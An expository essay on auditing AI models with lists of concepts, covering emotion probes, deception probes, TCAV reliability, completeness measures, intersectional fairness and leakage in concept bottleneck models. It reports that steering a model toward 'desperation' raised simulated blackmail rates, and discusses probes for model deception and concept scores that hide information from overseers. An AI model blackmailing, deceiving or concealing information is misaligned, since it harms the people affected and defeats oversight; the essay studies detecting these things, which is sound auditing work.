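Translation loses distinctions even between two well-documented languages. The data behind *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) include 19 Korean and 27 English emotion words that have no translation in the other language. Another 209 Korean words each have a single English equivalent, but some have the same one, so they translate into only 157 English words. An auditor who translated a list of those 209 words into English would lose 52 entries, even though every word has a translation.

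### Emotion words inside a language model

Anthropic researchers have looked for emotion concepts in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 English words. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over those stories to get $\bar{a}_e$ for emotion $e$, then subtracted the average for all the emotions:

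$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{a}_{e'}$$

The researchers removed patterns that also occur in emotionally neutral text and used what remained as a probe for that emotion. These probes matter for safety because, according to Goldenberg and Gross, pushing the activations towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%, and pushing them the other way reduced it to zero.

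The researchers write that they "generated a list of 171 diverse words". They give no rule for choosing them, either there or where they print the full list. The list includes "sleepy", "lazy" and "worthless" but not "curious", "confused" or "disappointed". Every word is English, and the model's own stories determined what each one meant. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, calls the 171 directions "human-chosen axes" and notes that probes based on them cannot detect anything wholly outside them. A Korean emotion without an English name would probably resemble some mixture of English ones, so the probes might respond to it, but auditors would report it under the nearest English word.

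The main dimensions of the model's emotion vectors matched human ratings of valence (a correlation of 0.81) and arousal (0.66), the same two dimensions that language families share. This match isn't evidence that the 171 categories are universal, because Sofroniew and colleagues expected much simpler models of word meaning to show a similar structure. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) confirms that simple word vectors, built only from which words tend to appear near each other in text, reproduce much of the evidence that emotions can be decoded from the model. Word vectors can't account for the effect on blackmail, so the probes can be useful to an auditor even if they capture an English idea of desperation.

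*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) argues more directly that models represent emotions in a universal way, and tests this in several languages. The researchers chose languages that Llama 3.1 officially supports and that already have good emotion datasets. The test therefore leaves out languages in which nobody has yet tried to apply the usual emotion categories, where an exception to the claim would be most likely.

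Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, were more explicit about their choices. They took 26 emotion categories from psychological research and left out one more, sexual desire, because it might lead a model to produce taboo content. For each category, they compiled separate English and Chinese word lists from large word-association studies, then kept up to ten words whose features in a sparse autoencoder best matched those of the category's name. Because they used the same 26 categories for both languages, their method could not find a Chinese emotion outside those categories.

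### The same word, applied differently

Sometimes the word translates well but people still disagree about what it covers. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 10,962 items in seven languages, in which the correct emotion for the same text or picture can depend on the language. The benchmark was designed to capture such differences, so its size doesn't show how common they are. It is also about emotion, so it doesn't measure how much countries differ over what is offensive or disrespectful. To measure that, an auditor needs raters from each country to judge the same replies.

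The majority label can depend on how many raters the auditor recruits from each country. In a hypothetical case, an assistant addresses an elderly user by first name, and 70% of raters in country A but only 20% in country B call this disrespectful. If the auditor recruits equally from both, 45% of all raters object and the majority label is "respectful". If three-quarters of the raters come from country A, 57.5% object and the label becomes "disrespectful". Opinion within each country is the same in both samples, and the auditor may have recruited more people in A only because it was cheaper.

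Raters also disagree with their compatriots. If a share $p_A$ of raters in one country and $p_B$ in the other object to the reply, a random rater from each will disagree with probability

$$p_A(1 - p_B) + p_B(1 - p_A)$$

In the example, two raters from different countries disagree 62% of the time, compared with 42% for two raters from country A and 32% for two from country B, so nationality makes a real difference. If the shares were instead 55% and 45%, the majority labels would still differ, but two raters from different countries would disagree 50.5% of the time and two from the same country 49.5%. An auditor who compared only the majority labels would then report a cultural divide even though nationality made almost no difference.

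"Offensive" and "respectful" are thick concepts, meaning that they both describe and evaluate, so raters who disagree about a model's reply may understand it in the same way but have different values. More training for the raters wouldn't remove that disagreement and might hide it.

### What each remedy costs

An auditor who works in several countries has four main options, each of which preserves a different kind of comparison.

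| Remedy | What stays comparable | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Translate one list | The wording, and apparently the scores | Questions may name the wrong group, and a poor translation can look like low bias |
| Build a list in each country | Different models in the same country | Scores from different countries can't be compared |
| Keep a common core and add local items | Scores on the core | The core may be small, and may reflect the country it came from |
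| Report how raters divided | Each country's view of the same replies | No single label or pass mark |

Translating concepts is attractive because comparison requires something fixed. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses the same 21 emotion words for twelve models for this reason. That works when only the model changes, but when the language changes too, a difference in scores may come from the model, the translation or the society, and the auditor can't tell which.

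Local lists avoid this problem, but their results can't be compared across cultures. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* explains that experts supplied the criteria for grading each answer in the IndQA benchmark. IndQA tests knowledge of Indian culture, not bias, but a bias test built this way would have the same limit. If a model scored 60% on an Indian test and 70% on a Korean one, the Korean test might have had easier questions or more lenient criteria.

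A common core with local additions is usually the best compromise. With KoBBQ, auditors can use the 107 transferred templates to compare results with the American test, and the other 161 to see how models handle stereotypes specific to Korea. They should publish the two scores separately, because an average of both could not be compared with the score from any other test. One weakness of this core is that every template in it began as an American stereotype. The core might have been different if Koreans had written the first test and Americans had adapted it, so auditors who design a new test should collect proposals from every country before deciding which concepts are common to all of them.

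An auditor can report disagreement among raters alongside any of these remedies, and doing so takes little extra work if the auditor has already recorded each rater's country. A company that needs a yes or a no will still have to decide whose objections count, but it will know that it is making that decision. An auditor whose system serves only one country does not need international comparisons and can use a local list of concepts.

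### When the local majority writes the list

Local lists also have a political problem. The people who write them may belong to the country's majority, or rely on its opinion, and the majority may not notice how it treats others.

Jin and colleagues surveyed Koreans about the stereotypes in KoBBQ and removed any that more than half of the respondents said didn't exist. For most categories, they also required more than two-thirds of the remaining respondents to name the same group. After all the checks, templates on sexual orientation fell from 25 to 12 and those on political orientation from 28 to 11. They conclude that the Korean public doesn't have a wide range of biases on these subjects. That may be true, but the rules could also remove stereotypes that do exist. Gay Koreans may face stereotypes that most of the public has never had to think about, and a survey balanced by age and gender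 would include few gay people. If conservatives attribute a fault to progressives and progressives attribute it to conservatives, neither group reaches two-thirds, even though both sides hold a strong stereotype.

Caste raises the same difficulty. Recruiting annotators by country, as Vedula and colleagues did, doesn't ensure that any of them are Dalits. *IndiCASA* (2025), which introduces a dataset of Indian stereotypes, describes caste hierarchies as fluid and highly dependent on context. A national list that ranks castes in a fixed order could therefore be wrong in some regions, and could make one group's account of the hierarchy look official.

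An imported list is no more neutral, because it reflects the majority view of another country. The survey also had a good purpose, to stop researchers from filling the test with stereotypes that hardly anyone holds. An auditor can keep that safeguard without giving the majority a veto by recording how many people in the general public recognise each item and whether members of the group concerned report it. Items that only the group reports would stay on the list with a note saying so. DisaBench went further and let disabled contributors reject categories.

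An outside standard can also set a minimum list of concepts that local surveys may not remove. The demographic groups in KoBBQ draw on an earlier Korean dataset, whose makers consulted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and South Korea's human rights commission. Sexual orientation therefore remained a category even after the survey cut half of its templates.

The risk is greater with offence than with stereotypes. A bias test that includes a local stereotype penalises models for repeating it, whereas a local test of offensiveness penalises them for whatever most raters dislike. In a country where most people object to gay couples, such a test would mark a model down for mentioning one in a story. The auditor can report that 80% of local raters found the story offensive, but can't determine from that result whether the model should stop telling such stories.

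## Turning a concept into a test

Even when everyone agrees on what "deception" means, the auditor still has to turn the word into a test. The auditor must choose examples of deception and of its absence, someone to label them, a layer of the model to read, and a score that counts as a finding. Two auditors who share a definition can make different choices and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

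### Which examples stand for the concept

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much some of these choices matter. They trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small language model. For each factual sentence in the training data, they told the model to pretend to be an honest person in one example and a deceptive person in another, then supplied the sentence as its reply. Each probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer the probe read and 2.5% for the choice of facts. On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wording accounted for 71.0%.

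The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive reply above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained with the usual wording reached 0.984 on a game whose prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it knew. Training with a wording about dishonesty under pressure raised the second score to 0.697.

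Across ten datasets, the usual wording averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset gave 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the results, so this is an upper limit. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that an auditor who knows which kind of deception to expect could get close to it. "Deception" is therefore too broad to be a single entry on a list of concepts to check. The auditor should say which kinds the test covers, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure.

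A probe's name can also be misleading. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and points out that some "deception" probes are in effect lie detectors, because of the examples their developers trained them on. Such probes might miss a model that deceives by telling only part of the truth.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar problem with images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, they explained one scene-classifying network twice, using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20K and Pascal. The concepts that best predicted the answer "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. They also used each collection to name the same 123 neurons in the network, and 60 of them received very different names. One was named "pool table" with ADE20K and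 "horse" with Pascal.

They then computed TCAV directions for 32 concepts from each collection and compared each pair by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Two identical directions score 1 and two perpendicular ones score 0. The average score was below 0.1, although both sets of directions detected their concepts well. This is possible because a space with hundreds of dimensions has many directions that separate the same pictures, and any of them may work as a detector. But TCAV tests what happens when the activations move along the direction, so two good detectors for "dog" could lead to different conclusions about whether the network uses that concept.

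Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20K pictures. They recommend using examples that resemble the model's training data, which is hard for an outside auditor who doesn't know what the training data were.

### Concepts that are too hard, or too many

If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets and showers, those objects should be easier for it to learn than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that all five concepts in the bathroom explanation they examined (toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door) were harder to learn. They scored each concept and class by how well a classifier ranked pictures that contained it above pictures that didn't, adjusting for how common it was. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes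 they were meant to explain. For the CUB bird photographs, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

The bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues did far better on bird attributes, partly because they trained their whole network on those attributes, while Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the features of a network trained on other pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues also adjusted their scores as if every attribute were as rare as a single species, which lowered them. How hard a concept is to detect therefore depends partly on the network and the measure. An auditor should check this in the model under audit, because a test of a concept's influence means little if a probe can barely find the concept there.

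People struggle with long lists too. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants to tick the concepts they saw in pictures and then guess the network's answer from four options. Participants found 71.7% of the concepts that were in a picture when the list had eight entries, 61.0% when it had 16 and 56.8% when it had 32. The median time per picture rose from 17 to 46 seconds. With eight concepts, they guessed the network's answer correctly 64.8% of the time, hardly better than the 60.0% for participants who saw only example pictures. Most participants preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts, while some methods at the time used more than a thousand.

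This limits how many concepts a person can use to follow a single decision, but not how many separate tests an auditor can run by computer. These participants missed more than a quarter of the concepts even on the shortest list, so an auditor who needs people to label examples should ask about a few concepts at a time.

### What counts as absence

The examples without the concept also affect what a test measures. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show this with a network trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. They wanted directions for medical concepts such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures". The classifiers were 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random pictures of skin, and 60–75% accurate when they were pictures that experts had marked as lacking the feature.

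Regular and irregular structures are opposite concepts, but the second set, which looks better, made their directions more similar to each other than to almost any other concept's. The researchers think this is because both concepts now had the same negative examples. Each direction may have come to mean little more than "has vascular structures".

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of negatives gave meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts, even though the scores mostly agreed across layers and irregular features pushed the network towards "malignant", as a dermatologist would expect. An auditor would therefore have been wrong to accept the scores because they made medical sense.

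An auditor of a hiring model might train a probe for disability, using résumés that mention a disability as positives and résumés with no personal details as negatives. The probe may then learn to detect any personal detail, including religion or parenthood. Adding résumés that mention religion or parenthood but not disability to the negatives would make the test more specific.

Chance also affects the score, because auditors often draw the negative examples at random. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) report that a TCAV score can be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the direction shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. But the variance of the score often stops falling, because the score depends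 only on the signs of the sensitivities, and a sensitivity close to zero can still change sign even when the direction is precise.

Averaging the scores from $s$ independent runs is more reliable. If one run has variance $\sigma^2$, the average has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{T}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{s}$$

An auditor with 2,000 random examples should therefore divide them among several runs instead of using them all in one. But averaging the runs only removes the effect of chance differences between the samples. In the melanoma case, every run would have had the same unsuitable kind of negative example.

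### Layers that disagree and concepts that blend

Nicolson and colleagues also found that a test's result can depend on which layer is tested. In the melanoma network, testing one layer suggested that a ruler in the photograph made the network more likely to predict malignancy, and testing a later layer suggested the opposite. The classifiers for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy was no reason to trust one over the other.

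To see how common this is, they calculated the share $q$ of layers in which a concept's TCAV score was higher than that of random directions, and from it a consistency score:

$$S = |2q - 1|$$

A score of 1 means all layers agree, and 0 means they split evenly. The average was 0.87 for an ordinary image classifier and 0.84 for networks trained on artificial pictures of coloured shapes. Most results were fairly consistent, but 14% of those for the classifier and 23% of those for the other networks scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

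Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of layer hardly affected how well a probe detects deception, but they compared only three layers. Nicolson and colleagues asked a different question, whether a concept pushes the output up or down. An auditor who only wants to detect a concept can worry less about the layer than one who wants to know what the model does with that concept.

The direction for one concept can also pick up some of the meaning of another. In one set of artificial pictures, triangles came in several colours, but only triangles were red. A network trained on these pictures learned to recognise striped triangles, and TCAV indicated that redness helped. Yet the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably wasn't relying on colour. The direction for "red" had picked up some of the meaning of "triangle". Comparing the directions for related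 concepts can reveal this overlap before the auditor reports an effect.

### Who applies the labels

Expert labels are expensive, so developers increasingly ask an AI model to label the examples. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared labels from three such models with existing labels. In the table, the first figure in each cell is precision (how often the model was right when it applied a label) and the second is recall (the share of correct labels it found).

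| Labelling model | Artificial shapes, 42 concepts | Celebrity faces, 39 concepts | Birds, 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

The models did worst on plain shapes and colours, perhaps because their training data included few artificial pictures. A program generated these pictures, so their correct labels are the most certain. Crowd workers labelled the birds, so some of the disagreements there may be the workers' mistakes.

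Debole and colleagues then built bottleneck models from the AI labels. One of them identified the target shape almost as well as a model built from the correct labels (0.96 against 0.99 on a scale up to 1). But its concepts scored only 0.31 for accuracy, compared with 0.99 for the model built from the correct labels. On the faces, every model scored at least 0.95 at predicting the celebrity's gender, however poor its concepts were. Accurate final answers are therefore no evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

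The researchers concluded that AI models were not yet an accurate substitute for expert labels. They tested small, cheap models in early 2025 and expected larger ones to do better, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the best models do now. The variation between datasets is still a reason to check any AI labeller on a sample of the audit's own examples, because a model that labels birds well may not label pity or manipulation well.

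### What score counts as a finding

An auditor can learn little from a test's score without knowing what a worthless test would score. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, applied this idea to the measures that researchers use to judge explanations. They started with a perfect explanation of a network's last layer, taken from that layer's weights, and replaced parts of the explanation with random numbers. A sound measure should give the randomised versions worse scores.

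Two earlier measures failed. One ignored the importance that the explanation assigned to each concept, so it still gave a perfect score when those importances were random. The other trained a small network to reconstruct the model's answers from the concepts. The network matched the model's top answer 97.6% of the time when both the concepts and the importances were random, but only 9.0% of the time with the perfect explanation.

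Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, allows only a simple sum. If $c_k$ is the strength of concept $k$ in a picture and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its stated importance for class $i$, the explanation predicts the output

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_k$$

SURF compares this prediction with the model's real output for every class, not just the top one. It converts both outputs to probabilities and reports how much of the probability is in the wrong place. The error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 with everything random. One published method for explaining image classifiers matched the top answer 98.9% of the time but had an error of 0.628. SURF works only on a network's last layer, but an auditor can use random or irrelevant concepts to check a test at any layer.

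Another check is to change the input. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested two AI systems that look for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in photographs of the retina. They blacked out parts of each picture to see whether a concept's score changed more when more of the relevant evidence was missing. They also added a date or a logo, which should make no difference, and repeated the analysis on unchanged pictures.

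One system, a vision-language model, passed the first check for blood vessels in all four datasets, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.71. For lesions, the correlations were between 0.18 and 0.45, and none was statistically significant. Yet its explanations for lesions hardly changed when the researchers added a date. A test can be stable because it responds too little to the evidence, so an auditor needs to check that relevant changes affect the results, as well as checking that irrelevant changes do not.

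No concept or system did best on every check, so a good result for one concept on a list doesn't mean the others will do well. The study used only 40 pictures and no clinicians, and its black patches don't look like anything in a real eye, so its figures are weak evidence about these two systems. The checks would still suit many other audits.

### A procedure for checking a test

An auditor can combine these checks as follows.

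1. Write down the main version of the test before running it, including the examples, the negatives, the labeller, the layer and the cutoff for a finding.
2. Vary the example set. Use a second source of examples and a second kind of negative, and repeat any random draw several times.
3. Try irrelevant concepts, such as whether a résumé has an even number of lines. If 20 out of 100 of them count as findings, the cutoff is too low or the test is unsound.
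4. Compare labellers on a shared sample, including people who know the concept well, and rerun the test with each set of labels.
5. Record how often the verdict flips, meaning how many of the other versions disagree with the main one.

Combining two example sets, two kinds of negative, two labellers and three layers gives 24 versions of the test. If the main version shows no gender effect but six of the other 23 do, the verdict changes in 26% of the alternatives. This isn't the probability that the verdict is wrong, because all 24 versions may share a mistake. But the pattern can help locate a problem. If all six used the same labeller, the auditor should check the labels first. If they have nothing obvious in common, the auditor should report that the test hasn't yet shown whether the model uses gender.

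## Measuring what the list leaves out

Even if an audit tests soundly for every concept on its list, the model's output may depend on something that isn't on the list. An auditor can estimate how much of the output the listed concepts don't account for, without knowing what the missing concepts are.

### The gap in bits

Let $X$ be the model's input, $Y$ its output and $C$ the values of the listed concepts for that input. The gap is

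$$I(Y; X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the output when only the listed concepts are known, and $H(Y \mid X, C)$ is the uncertainty when the whole input is known as well. The gap between the two is the information about the output that the input adds to the listed concepts. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, the second term is zero and the gap is $H(Y \mid C)$.

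*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats a list as complete when this quantity is close to zero. In that paper, $Y$ is the correct answer, but an auditor should use the model's actual output as $Y$, because the list has to account for the model's mistakes too.

Suppose a tool invites applicants who have a degree, relevant experience or both. Half of applicants have a degree, half have experience, and the two are independent. The tool invites three applicants in four, so the uncertainty about its decision is

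$$H(Y) = -\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

If the list contains only "degree", an auditor can predict the decision for the half of applicants who have one. For the other half, the decision depends on experience, so the auditor has only a 50% chance of guessing it correctly. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the list accounts for 0.31 of the 0.81 bits, or 38%.

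Suppose the tool invites applicants who have exactly one of the two, on the theory that people with neither are unqualified and people with both will want too much money. It invites half of all applicants, so the uncertainty is one bit. Knowing whether an applicant has a degree removes none of it, because half of the applicants with a degree get an invitation and so do half of those without. A list with both concepts is enough to predict every decision, but either concept alone is no help, so an auditor who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters.

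Whether a large gap is a bad sign depends on what the audit's list contains. If it contains only race and gender, the gap for a fair hiring model should be large, since its decisions should depend on other things. But if the list contains legitimate reasons for hiring someone, such as skills, experience and qualifications, and these leave most of the decision unexplained, something else is influencing it, though the size of the gap isn't enough to identify what.

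The gap also depends on which inputs the auditor uses. In *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), models sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types under a rule the researchers wrote. The rule depended partly on whether a robot's feet were pointy or flat. The feet came in ten shapes, but the training pictures showed only six, and one version of the list named those six separately. For the training robots, this list was as complete as one that said "pointy or flat". In the test, 40% of robots had one of the other four shapes. Even after the researchers corrected every listed concept, the bottleneck model classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. With "pointy or flat" on the list, the figures were 91% and 93%. An auditor should therefore measure the gap on inputs like those the model will receive in use.

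### Scoring a list for completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an earlier and more practical measure, which asks how accurate a model could be if it had only the listed concepts to work with. They first score each input by how strongly its activations point in each concept's direction. They then train a small network to turn those scores back into activations, and feed the result through the remaining layers of the original model. If $A_C$ is the best accuracy that this achieves, $A_M$ the accuracy of the original model and $A_0$ the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

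$$\eta = \frac{A_C - A_0}{A_M - A_0}$$

If the original model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 70% of the time, the score is 0.5.

The score can reveal a problem that tests of individual concepts miss. Yeh and colleagues point out that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still fall far short of explaining a model's predictions. They also extend the "exactly one" rule to any number of concepts, so that the answer depends on whether an odd number of them is present. A list that leaves out just one relevant concept then scores 0, the same as an empty list, even if it includes the other 19 of 20.

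The score depends on the choice of baseline. In the "degree or experience" case, an auditor who knows only whether each applicant has a degree can predict 75% of decisions. That gives a score of 0.5 against a coin toss, but 0 against always guessing "invite", which is also right 75% of the time. The measure in bits doesn't require choosing a baseline. The list still scores 0.31 bits on it, because it counts how certain each prediction is as well as whether it is right.

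Yeh and colleagues compare predictions with the correct labels, which makes their score less useful for studying a model's errors. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare them with the model's own outputs instead. Their main result concerns concepts that a program extracts from the activations and can use to rebuild them. They prove that

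$$\text{completeness error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

where $L$ limits how much the output can change for a given change in the activations. If the program can rebuild the activations perfectly, no information about the output is missing. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program may rebuild the activations badly and still keep everything that matters to the output. Hand-picked lists don't usually come with a way to rebuild the activations, so an auditor has to measure their completeness directly.

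An auditor can measure what the list leaves out by labeling a sample of inputs for every listed concept and training a classifier to predict the model's outputs from those labels alone. The classifier's average uncertainty about the actual outputs on unseen inputs estimates $H(Y \mid C)$. A poor classifier makes the gap look larger than it is, so the auditor should try several and keep the lowest estimate, then confirm it on fresh data.

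### Fair on each trait, unfair on the combination

The "exactly one" rule becomes a fairness problem if the two concepts are race and gender. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. With 50 people in each group, the results are as follows:

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
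| Black applicants | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| White applicants | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1.00 for both race and gender, the best possible result. But the tool accepts everyone in two of the four groups that combine race and gender, and nobody in the other two, so the lowest impact ratio among those groups is 0. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

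A table that crosses race with sex, like New York's, would expose this tool, but not one that does the same with a third trait. Suppose half the people in each group are disabled, and the tool treats non-disabled applicants as in the table but reverses every decision for disabled ones. It now accepts half of every group, including 25 of the 50 Black men and 25 of the 50 Black women, so every ratio in the crossed table is 1.00. Comparing disabled with non-disabled applicants overall would show no difference either. The auditor would find the pattern only by crossing all three traits.

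A real tool is unlikely to follow such a neat rule, but milder versions can arise unintentionally. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. According to a survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments found that common methods for making models fairer often equalise results on each trait but leave substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of traits. Such gaps are a particular risk when developers train a model to pass the same single-trait tests the auditor will run.

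### Why an auditor can't check every group

Crossing $d$ yes-or-no traits gives $2^d$ groups. Three traits give eight groups, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Most of these groups would be too small to study. If an auditor could test all 1,024 groups from ten traits at the usual 5% significance level, about 51 would show a statistically significant difference by chance, even if the model treated everyone alike.

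Kearns and colleagues reduce the statistical problem by multiplying each group's gap in selection rate by the group's share of the population. They can then estimate the results for all the groups from a fairly modest sample, but very small groups hardly count. Even if a tool rejects every member of a group that makes up 0.1% of applicants, that group's result can't exceed 0.001.

Computation is a harder obstacle. To find the worst-treated group, an auditor has to find a rule, such as "women under 30 with a disability", that picks out people whom the model accepts at an unusually low rate. Kearns and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to learning to predict the model's decisions from protected traits, which no known method can do quickly in every case, even for groups defined by simple combinations of traits.

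Their proof also suggests a practical approach, because ordinary machine learning often succeeds on problems that are intractable in the worst case. An auditor can train a classifier to predict the decisions from the protected traits, then examine the groups for which it predicts rejection. Kearns and colleagues did this with simple regressions on a dataset with 18 protected attributes, and they trained models that treated a very large family of groups approximately equally. But a plain linear regression would find nothing in the table above, because neither race nor gender predicts acceptance on its own. The auditor needs a method that can combine traits, and even then the search can miss a badly treated group.

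An auditor also can't demand equal treatment for every possible group. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect model is "unfair" to the group made up of the people it was wrong about. The auditor therefore has to choose concepts here too, by deciding in advance which traits may define a group and how many of them to combine.

### Scores that carry more than their concept

In a concept bottleneck model, the scores for the listed concepts can also carry information that the list leaves out. Such a model often represents a concept as a number, such as 0.93 for "bone spurs", instead of a plain yes. If training rewards accurate answers, the model may learn to encode other information in the exact value of that number. This is called leakage. It usually arises as a by-product of training, unlike the concealment that researchers deliberately train into models.

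*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using a list of concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for grade. A doctor then doesn't know what the score means, and may unknowingly erase the information about spread when correcting the grade.

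They propose two measures. Write $c_i$ for the true value of a concept, $\hat{c}_i$ for the model's score and $y$ for the correct answer. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that the score carries about the answer:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\big(0,\ s(\hat{c}_i) - s(c_i)\big)$$

Here $s(v) = I(v; y)/H(y)$ is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that knowing $v$ removes. In the "degree or experience" example, the true value of "degree" carries 38% of the information about the decision. If the model's score for "degree" carried 80%, its concepts-task leakage would be 0.42. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two scores carry about each other:

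$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ r(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

Here $r(a, b) = I(a; b)/\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$ measures how closely two quantities are related, on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the true relationship matters because some concepts are related in reality. If most applicants with degrees also have experience, the two scores should be related.

Ordinary accuracy figures can miss leakage entirely. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that classify artificial pictures of coloured shapes. Both models got essentially every concept and every answer right. The researchers then replaced the models' concept scores with the true values, which should not lower accuracy if each score measures the concept it is named for. One model matched a classifier trained on the true values, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. Both leakage measures were clearly higher for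 the model that fell short.

Incomplete lists make leakage worse. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets, the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts fell from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. They trained models at three levels of emphasis on the concepts, and the incomplete list led to more leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, the information the model's scores add about the answer once the true concepts are known. On this definition, leakage can't exceed the gap in the list, because the scores come from the input. An auditor shouldn't measure completeness from the model's scores alone, because scores that leak can predict the output well and make a short list look complete.

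To estimate this quantity, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the concepts and scores together, then compare the classifiers' uncertainty. In experiments where the amount of leakage was known, the estimates mostly rose and fell with it. However, they depended on the type of classifier, and some were negative, which is impossible for real information. An auditor should treat a small estimate with caution, especially one based on little data.

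Skirzyński and colleagues used a simpler check that needs no true labels. They rounded each of a model's scores to 0 or 1 and fed the rounded scores back in. Rounding changes none of the model's stated concepts, so a model that relied only on those concepts would lose little accuracy. Models built on automatically generated lists lost about as much accuracy from rounding as from having their scores replaced with true values. For one such list, replacing the scores with true values had cut a standard bottleneck model's accuracy from 72% to 54%.

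### Is some leakage necessary?

Most researchers who study leakage want to remove it. Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage makes a model look understandable when it isn't, because people can't supervise decisions that depend on information they can't see. For example, the visible explanation for rejecting an applicant might be lack of experience, when the "experience" score also contained information about age.

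Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a training penalty that pushes each score to carry only information about its own concept. On two sets of artificial pictures with very incomplete concept lists, ordinary bottleneck models were right at least 99.9% of the time. The strictest penalty reduced accuracy to 25% on one set and 30% on the other. Almudévar and colleagues see this drop as showing how little the ordinary models had relied on the listed concepts, not as a failure. On photographs, the penalty reduced accuracy much less, by about four percentage points for birds and two for animals, but it didn't remove all the leakage.

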